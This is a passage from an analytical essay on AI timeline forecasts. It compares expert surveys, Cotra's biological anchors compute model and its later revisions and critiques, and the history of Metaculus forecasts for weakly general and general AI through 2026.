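For the second sample, a panel, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They kept the original definition of HLMI and could match 49 forecasts to the same person's earlier one. The panel's median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away in 2016 to 57 years away in 2019.

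The change among the 49 people in the panel was not statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues analysed both question formats together, though it would be striking in a larger sample. Split by format, it was significant among those who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03) but far from significant among those who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). One low p-value among several tests is weak evidence. The panel's answers show no sign that the researchers had shortened their timelines between 2016 and 2019.

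For 13 of 18 narrower milestones, the main sample's 2019 forecast was earlier than the 2016 one. The date for an AI-written bestseller, for example, moved about 25 years earlier, to 2034. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for the milestones and their date for HLMI, so respondents do not seem to have extrapolated their HLMI forecasts from the progress they expected in the next decade or two.

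### Why the median was later than in 2012 and 2013

| Survey | Respondents | What has to arrive | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | A subset of the same authors | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
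| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI authors; 101 robotics experts | Müller and Bostrom's definition | 2061; 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of paid tasks | 2043; 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 machine learning authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2076 |

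Aggregation explains about four of the 21 years between 2040 and 2061, the smallest part of the gap. Müller and Bostrom took a plain median of the years respondents gave. The equivalent from 2016, using only the fixed-probabilities format, is 40 years, which AI Impacts gives as 2057. The 2061 figure comes from averaging fitted curves and including answers from the fixed-years format.

The change in who was surveyed explains more of the difference, roughly ten years. Without its AGI group, Müller and Bostrom's survey would have had a median of about 2050, the same as among the most-cited authors it surveyed. The machine learning authors surveyed in 2016 were more like those authors than like people who attend AGI conferences.

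The remaining difference is about seven years, from 2050 to 2057. The stricter definition may explain only part of it, because the second survey was also taken three years later. The most-cited authors had put HLMI 37 years away in 2013, and the 2016 respondents put it 40 years away. If people think in distances ("about forty years") rather than dates, the change from "most professions" to "every task" added only three years to the forecast.

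Other comparisons give different estimates of the definition's effect. Walsh returned to the weak definition and still got 2061, which suggests that the definition hardly matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a 25-year difference between 90% and 99% of tasks, most likely because their respondents saw several milestones side by side and spread them out, while people who see only one definition answer a vaguer question about when AI will be as good as humans. Differences between the samples could also hide some of the effect. Many of the most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom were from the United States, and the 2016 survey found that North Americans gave late dates. The machine learning authors were more international and might have given a date earlier than 2050 under the weak definition, in which case the stricter wording added more years than the difference between the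 two surveys shows.

Researchers could have settled this by giving each definition to a random half of one sample, as Grace and colleagues did with their two formats. The 2019 survey comes closest, with a forecast of 2060 under the weaker definition and 2076 under the stricter one. But only the 49 panel members received the stricter definition, and their forecast in 2016 was already four years later than the full sample's.

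## Cotra's compute model of 2020 and her revision of 2022

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive, whereas the surveys up to 2019 had let researchers give dates without explaining them. She treated computing power as the main constraint on AI progress. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, projected how much a developer could afford in each future year, and worked out when a developer would probably be able to afford enough.

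In a 2021 interview titled *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined "transformative" AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that now doubles in about 25 years would then double in two and a half. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her model, suggests that somewhat different definitions would probably have led to the same estimates of the computation required.

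### How much computation training would take

The model measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, more than any other system of 2019. Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative system would take. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and looked for biological quantities ("biological anchors") that might indicate how much computation it would take to produce it. All of the anchors assume the algorithms of 2020.

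She gave most weight to three anchors based on a neural network of roughly brain size. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The training cost is then a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of horizons

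A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, if the data is text). The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. When a language model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked at once, so its horizon is about one subjective second. A model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could judge the result. The number of horizons needed for training grows with the size of the network. Cotra put that size at about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

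Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three bands with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. The 8.8-hour band has a median training requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, that is enough for about 10¹⁴ separate stretches of experience, each 8.8 hours long.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
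| Lifetime | Learning nearly as efficient as a child's, with an allowance for cruder design | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
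| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

(Epoch AI's guide gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one. The weights above are those in Cotra's report.)

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative. Even the higher figure implied that a company might have been able to train transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion. She argued that if this were possible, some company would already have done it, so she ruled out all requirements below 10²³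 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

Cotra based the evolution anchor on 10²¹ creatures being alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a tiny worm's nervous system performing 10,000 FLOP per second. The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted it because a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If genome length determined how much compute training needs, training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had done it.

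The weights are Cotra's own judgement. She gave 80% to the claim that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and said she could see how someone else might choose a figure closer to a third. With that figure, the model's median compute requirement would be above the long-horizon anchor, regardless of computer prices.

### What a developer could afford

On the other side of the calculation, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards:

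- **Hardware.** The price of computation halves every two and a half years, and levels off after a roughly millionfold improvement.
- **Spending.** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's annual output, a ceiling she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
- **Algorithms.** Researchers halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

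Multiplying the three gives effective compute, the amount of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The table below is an illustration, not Cotra's output. It assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every two and a half years, leaves out the limits on algorithmic progress, and starts from a US economy of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year.

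| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP it buys | Gain from algorithms since 2025 | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1bn | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $6bn | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 4 | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2035 | $32bn | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 16 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2040 | $181bn | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 64 | 3 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $440bn | 1 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ | 256 | 1 × 10³⁴ |
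| 2050 | $510bn | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 1,024 | 2 × 10³⁵ |

Effective compute passes the short-horizon median in about 2036, the genome median in 2043 and the medium-horizon median in 2047. It passes the lifetime median before all of these, so the medium-horizon anchor raises the combined weight of the anchors passed from 35% to 65%, taking it past 50%. The long-horizon median follows around 2060 and the evolution median in the 2070s, or later once the limits on algorithms apply.

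Cotra's actual model is less abrupt, because each anchor is a distribution that spans many orders of magnitude. For each year, the model adds up the probability that a developer could afford the required compute. According to Epoch AI's guide, this gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra assumed that if even the evolution anchor was too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

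These are probabilities that someone could afford the training run, and building the system could take longer. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation and other unforeseen bottlenecks could cause delays, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Her own 2020 forecast was close to the model's, with a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

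The date Cotra's model gives depends heavily on the trends in hardware prices, training budgets and algorithmic efficiency. Superforecasters predicted all three in the 2022 forecasting tournament. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' medians into the model and left the anchors unchanged, the probability of transformative AI was 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs gave about 46% by 2050. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* attributes much of the gap to the halving time for computer prices. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of actual prices and budgets already contradicted some of the superforecasters' predictions, even though they had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

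### The revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra published a new personal forecast that was about ten years earlier.

| Probability of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. This roughly tripled the odds, so she was treating what she had learned and thought since 2020 as about three times likelier if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 than if it would not. Her median was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 years away in 2022.

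Cotra listed her reasons for the revision roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what AI would have to do. In 2020, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, for example, AI systems that made the field progress ten times faster would cut that to one year. The expected effect on the world is the same, but the first system to trigger it can be smaller and less versatile. One commenter objected that this assumes a shortage of researchers. The commenter argued that many advances of the previous two years had combined simple, familiar techniques with enormous amounts of computation, and that automated researchers would still have to wait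 for their experiments to run.

The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought that a transformative model would have to master unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability might require very long episodes. She had since seen little evidence that the ability could be trained without much compute. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need this ability, because the model could learn from large amounts of existing code and stay close to what it had seen in training. She now expected efficient learning to come later, with the help of such models.

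Next, she added an anchor for enlarging language models to about the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one subjective second, while her short-horizon anchor had a median horizon of 32, so the new anchor needs roughly a thirtieth as much computation as the short-horizon one.

Her fourth reason was that spending and research progress depend on each other. The 2020 model had continued past trends at a fixed pace, but if AI products made money, investors would pay for more research into chips and algorithms, and AI systems might do part of that research.

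Progress since 2020 gave her two further reasons for the revision. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, which changed her view only modestly because she had already thought it 80% likely that scaling would work. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters had predicted. She was unsure how much weight to give this, since her method gave little indication of what models should be able to do in the near term.

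Finally, Cotra corrected the price of computation in 2020, which she had set almost ten times too high. For example, she had used a public rental price for chips, although large companies pay much less. In the illustration above, a starting price ten times lower brings the medium-horizon anchor forward by about four years.

Cotra also gave reasons for moving her forecast later, which she considered much weaker. She was surprised that companies had not sold language models more vigorously, for instance as assistants to write emails and do simple shopping. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how to divide computation between model size and data also suggested that a model of a given size should train on more data than she had assumed.

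Chinchilla showed how to train models more efficiently, but it pushed Cotra's forecast later. Her biological anchors model fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs. Chinchilla raised that data requirement, which increased the estimate of training compute. Had she fixed a level of performance instead, Chinchilla would have lowered the estimate. One reader thought Cotra was trusting the brain comparison too much if it could turn an efficiency gain into a longer forecast. This is a fair criticism, though the adjustment was small compared with those that made the forecast earlier.

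Cotra acknowledged that she had a reason to revise too little, because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look bad. She also acknowledged pressure to move towards earlier dates. Most people around her already expected AI soon, and for two years they had told her that her dates were too late, while almost nobody had said they were too early.

Several commenters noticed that her yearly probabilities were uneven. The new forecast put the yearly chance of transformative AI at 1.25% between 2026 and 2030, 3.3% from 2030 to 2036, 3.75% from 2036 to 2040, and 1% in the 2040s. Cotra replied that a period of high probability followed by a decline was not necessarily a mistake. She argued that developers could raise their budgets quickly because budgets were still low. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars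 on training and could not keep raising budgets as quickly.

The commenter who had raised the sudden drop agreed that growth would slow, but pointed out that the drop made sense only if Cotra was sure the slowdown would come close to 2040, and that anyone unsure of the timing should spread the decline over many years. Cotra also did not explain the dip in the late 2020s in her reply. Others suggested removing it by moving the 10% date from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and she had warned that all of the figures were volatile.

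Cotra shortened her forecast again after 2022. A commenter compared her later, informal figures with the 2020 model and found the probabilities about five times as high, at roughly 25% instead of 5% by 2028, and 50% instead of 10% by 2031 or 2032. The ratio is only a rough guide because the later figures were for a considerably weaker milestone than transformative AI, which exaggerates the change. The 2020 model also estimated when a training run would become affordable, not when it would be finished, which understates the change.

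### Davidson's extension and Crox's review

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that included AI systems speeding up AI research, which Cotra had left out in 2020. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander looked back at both models and thought that even 2043 seemed late. AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so something else in the calculation must have been too slow.

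Alexander drew on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but Crox found growth by a factor of 10.7 a year.

To see how this difference affects a forecast, suppose that transformative AI needs ten billion times (ten orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as developers have. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes 10 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. That is 18 years at 3.6 times a year and just under 10 years at 10.7 times. Cotra assumed even slower growth after 2025, because she expected the early growth in spending to slow. Her rates for that period combine to about 2.5 times a year, which would close the gap in 25 years.

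Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0 times. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but they had not allowed for developers running their chips for longer on each model.

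Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, researchers could do this with 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower pace, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Alexander argues that progress should instead be faster at the frontier of AI, where there was still plenty of room for improvement, than on matching AlexNet, an easy goal with few gains left to find.

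Cotra's adjustment accounted for the smaller part of this mistake. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, so she would have been well short of 3.0 even with the study's unadjusted figure. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also much less certain than counts of chips or dollars, because researchers have to infer efficiency by comparing models that differ in many ways.

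When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Alexander treats this as a partial vindication, because correcting two inputs produces a date in line with current opinion. However, that agreement doesn't show the date is accurate. Crox corrected how fast effective compute grows, which anyone can now check. The rerun still relies on the biological anchors for how much compute a transformative system needs, and that estimate can't be checked until such a system exists.

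Alexander argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters, which is largely right if growth is fast. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about seven years to cross with growth of 10.7 times a year but almost 18 at Cotra's later rates. She therefore had good reason to call the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her choice of anchors came to matter less only because growth was faster than she expected.

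He also says that recent measurements have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people seconds or minutes, yet they have not transformed the world economy. This confuses the length of task a finished system can complete, which the measurements track, with Cotra's horizon, which concerns the feedback a system needs during training. She explicitly allowed that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer tasks. The short-horizon anchor would be hard to defend if developers reached about 10³¹ effective FLOP without a transformative result.

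Other forecasters have kept effective compute but replaced Cotra's biological estimates of how much is needed. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra did, but derives the compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as training computation rises. The AI Futures model, in the version described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), originally used measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to set the effective compute needed for an automated programmer. All of these models assume that better algorithms can substitute for more chips at a steady rate. Using one growth rate for every skill is a simplification, because a method that cuts the compute needed to train language models by a factor of ten may help robotics much less.

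### The main objections and how they have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, paraphrases him as saying that people keep basing estimates on biology and keep concluding that AGI is about thirty years away. Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm change that no projection of "algorithmic progress" could capture, much as engineers in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane through more engine power alone. Since many people would be looking for new paradigms, he thought AGI would probably arrive well before 2050.

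In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the model but still found it useful. He regarded training one enormous network as a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when this becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, and a cleverer route could only make transformative AI arrive sooner. This argument answers Yudkowsky's point about new paradigms, but it also means that 2050 should not have been used as a median.

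If current forecasts are right, Yudkowsky was correct that Cotra's date was too late, but so far his reason has been wrong. Alexander finds no paradigm change between 2020 and 2026. The biggest departure from trend came around 2024, with models that use extra computation to reason before they answer, but he considers it too small to count. Existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed. The biological anchors model's median has also moved closer, from about thirty years away in 2020 to twenty in Davidson's 2023 version and five in Crox's 2025 rerun.

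The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue. If it continues for long enough, someone will be able to afford even a simulation of evolution. In the illustration above, cheaper hardware accounts for about a third of the growth in effective compute by 2047, measured in orders of magnitude, and larger budgets and better algorithms contribute about a third each. If hardware prices stayed at their 2025 level, the medium-horizon anchor would come within reach in about 2066 instead of 2047.

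Moore's law has mattered less than nostalgebraist expected, because Cotra's hardware projection was roughly correct for the early 2020s. He also remarked in passing that her algorithmic forecast came from a single paper on image classifiers and deserved little trust, and that forecast proved to be the weak point. His general complaint that a complicated model can depend on one or two hasty guesses has held up well.

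Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at Apollo Research, kept Cotra's framework and changed the inputs. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, his version had a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 75% by 2052. He correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident, because it used single values for the halving times of computer prices and algorithmic requirements. Cotra had spread her uncertainty about the requirement over nearly twenty orders of magnitude, but she included almost no uncertainty in her growth rates. As a result, the model put only about 8% on transformative AI being affordable by 2030, the median year in Crox's rerun. A wider range of growth rates would have put more probability on both early and late dates.

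## Metaculus forecasts since 2020

Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers at any time, whereas Cotra's model gave a new date only when someone changed its inputs. The site's two main questions on general AI therefore provide a running record of forecasters' opinions since 2020.

The older of the two Metaculus questions, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020 with a title that referred to "Artificial General Intelligence". A March 2023 copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has a different title but the same tests. Early reports of a Metaculus date for "AGI" may therefore refer to this easier question rather than the harder one, which opened in August 2020 and is about the first "general AI system".

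### From many curves to one median

Each forecaster draws a probability curve over future dates. Metaculus keeps each forecaster's latest curve, orders the curves from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. It then takes the weighted average of the curves and finds its median by the same method that gave 2050 for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

With 1,900 forecasters, the 60 or so who forecast most recently have half of the total weight, so the median can move by years even if most participants don't change their forecasts. Metaculus has also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which Alexander describes as an average weighted by each forecaster's past accuracy.

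The number of forecasters on Metaculus's question about weakly general AI grew from about 20 to 747 by mid-2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It had reached about 1,800 by October 2026. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suspects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that these forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

The two questions can stay open until the end of the 22nd century, and someone who correctly predicted in 2020 that the answer would be 2060 would wait forty years for any points. Metaculus also awards a "spot score" for the forecast a person holds at one fixed time. For the weak question, that time was 20 January 2020, two days after it opened, so very few current forecasters can earn one.

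The long wait also distorts forecasters' incentives. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and cares only about points she will receive in that time. The score rewards probability placed close to the true date, so she does best by putting all her probability within those ten years, even though she really gives later dates a 70% chance. There is no sign that many forecasters do this, and the first medians, which were decades away, suggest that they did not. But points give forecasters little reason to take care over the later half of their probability curves.

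### What each question requires

Both questions require one system to pass every test.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects |
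| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and standard controls | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
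| Integration | Able, for example, to explain its answers or report its progress in the game | Able, for example, to explain its answers or report its progress on the model |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the piano. Replacing "wide" with "narrow" makes "it" refer to the door.

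The weak question resolves when someone demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers credibly state that it could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later. For the general question, Longterm Wiki reproduces a rule that one successful demonstration each is enough for the Turing test and the robot. Metaculus staff decide whether the Turing test was well designed.

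### Tests that hold up resolution

The exam-style tests are no longer much of an obstacle. Large language models exceed the required SAT score, can reach 90% on MMLU, and have reached the required level on Winograd-style questions. However, the SAT condition also limits how many SAT papers the training data can contain, and data drawn from much of the internet may well have included more than ten. A system could therefore have the required mathematical ability and still not meet the condition as worded.

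The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, and no program ever won its silver prize. To meet the Turing test requirement, somebody would have to organise a comparable test, or a developer would have to claim that its system could pass one.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is harder to dismiss, since learning an unfamiliar game quickly is a real part of general ability. Specialised programs have explored its rooms, but with far more practice than the question's limit of a hundred hours, or about 22 million frames. Researchers commonly give Atari programs 200 million. The question also requires the same system to learn the game and take the SAT, and a company selling a chatbot has little reason to train it to play the game. A betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, opened when the Metaculus median was October 2025. One trader there bet "no" because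 of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

The robotics test may delay resolution of the general question for longer. 80,000 Hours considers this test too strict, because robotics lags behind and a system could do remote jobs or scientific research without being able to assemble a model car. It also considers the definition too lax, because it doesn't test for long projects or original scientific insight. Both criticisms are fair, since a system could transform office work without passing the model car test, or pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

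Because of these tests, the Metaculus dates also forecast something different from what many people mean by AGI. Matuschak, for example, called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it matched a well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks, but noted that Metaculus had stronger criteria even for weak AGI. Alexander quoted one of the hundred highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, who worried less about whether an AI could pass the tests for weak AGI within a decade than about whether any particular AI would take them all. The published median includes a guess about how long it will be before one does.

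### The two series

Most of the dates from 2024 on come from archived copies of the Metaculus pages, and earlier ones come from people who wrote about the forecasts at the time. The "middle half" runs from the date by which the community gave a 25% chance to the date by which it gave a 75% chance.

The weak question:

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 or 2055 | | The Decoder; Alexander |
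| 2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 | | Alexander |
| About a year before mid-2023 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| Probably 2024 | November 2027 | December 2025 to June 2032 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | | Anthony |
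| June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

The general question:

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | | 80,000 Hours |
| About a year before mid-2023 | Mid-2057 | | The Decoder |
| Mid-2023 | October 2031 | | The Decoder |
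| Probably 2024 | July 2032 | | Metaculus |
| About December 2024 | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
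| July 2026 | October 2032 | | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

The copies marked "probably 2024" and "about December 2024" have no reliable date. Their forecaster counts suggest that they are older than the dated copies from 2025. The years by which the second copy gives a 25% and a 50% chance also match those that 80,000 Hours reports for December 2024.

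Some accounts describe these medians as averages. 80,000 Hours captions a graph of the general question with a "mean" that fell from 50 years to five, but calls the 50 years a median in the text. The five-year figure can't have been a mean, because in February 2025, when the median was five years away, forecasters put 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199. Even if the rest of the distribution was as early as its quartiles allowed, with no probability on past dates, the mean was more than seven years away. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money betting market with the same criteria, does display a mean, so its "expected" year of about 2036 doesn't belong in the same series as the Metaculus medians.

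### The fall of 2022

The weak question's median had already fallen by more than twenty years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but most of that drop later reversed. Alexander estimates that forecasters added back about 15 years "for approximately no reason". The general question's median also moved later during 2021, while researchers were publishing plenty of evidence that larger models worked better.

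Then both medians dropped steeply. Alexander dates the fall in the weak question's median to around April 2022, when Google published its paper on PaLM. PaLM was a language model similar in design to GPT-3, but it was trained with more computing power and performed better. In May, DeepMind published a paper on Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was especially relevant to questions that require one system to do several unrelated things.

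Forecasters explained in the comments why they had changed their predictions. One wrote that PaLM showed Google could turn money into better models almost automatically, without needing a theoretical breakthrough. Another said the new results confirmed what work from GPT-3's time had predicted about how performance would grow with scale. He accepted that the results were predictable but argued that they still removed uncertainty.

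This second argument justifies some movement, but probably not a fall of more than ten years. Suppose a forecaster thought scaling was 80% likely to keep working, and gave weak AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if it did and no chance if it did not. Her forecast for 2030 would already be 40%, and full confirmation that scaling works should raise it only to 50%. A median in the 2040s makes sense only if forecasters had doubted that scaling would continue, or had not thought it through.

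Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that prominent events often lead people to revisit and discuss their timelines, and that they then change their minds because of arguments that were already available. He himself returned to the question in April and May 2022, after about two years without forecasting on it. The recency weighting would have amplified the effect of such returns, because each revised forecast counts as the most recent one.

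The timing is less certain than the PaLM explanation suggests. One participant in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, an online discussion from early 2023, thought the forecast for the general question turned in December 2021, before either paper. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify a month, and suggested early work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as a possible cause. The Decoder's figures of 2042 and 2057 for "a year ago" probably date from before the fall, since they would otherwise contradict Alexander.

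ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but neither changed the forecast for the weak question much. The simplest explanation is that forecasters already expected such models, because PaLM had convinced them that scaling would continue. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that many other people were convinced only when they could try the models themselves. The question's tests may also have mattered, because a better chatbot did not bring success at *Montezuma's Revenge* much closer.

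Someone in the same discussion fitted a straight line to the general question's medians, which were falling by 5.5 years per calendar year. On that trend, the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only data since the start of 2022, the line fell by 16 years per year and the two dates met on 31 October 2023. Another participant replied that the choice of model can decide the result, and that the same data could show one sudden drop followed by a nearly flat line. He was right, as the general median stayed between 2030 and 2033 in every reading above from mid-2023 to July 2026.

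### Later dates from 2025, and the reversal in 2026

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the weak question's median moved 14 months later, from April 2027 to June 2028. The passage of time alone would justify a larger move. In August 2025, forecasters placed roughly a third of the probability before 20 June 2026. Removing that third, with the same adjustment that moved Müller and Bostrom's median from 2040 to about 2044, would have moved this median to around the end of 2028 or early 2029. If anything, forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about the remaining years.

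Between February and October 2025, the general question's median moved from April 2030 to June 2033. The same calculation accounts for at most about half of that shift, so the rest had another cause.

A change in who was forecasting may account for much of the rest. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 in February to 1,741 in August. Under the weighting rule, the newest 56 or so had half the total weight, so the 242 newcomers could have moved the median even if nobody became more sceptical. The stored copies do not show how much of the change came from newcomers and how much from people who changed their minds.

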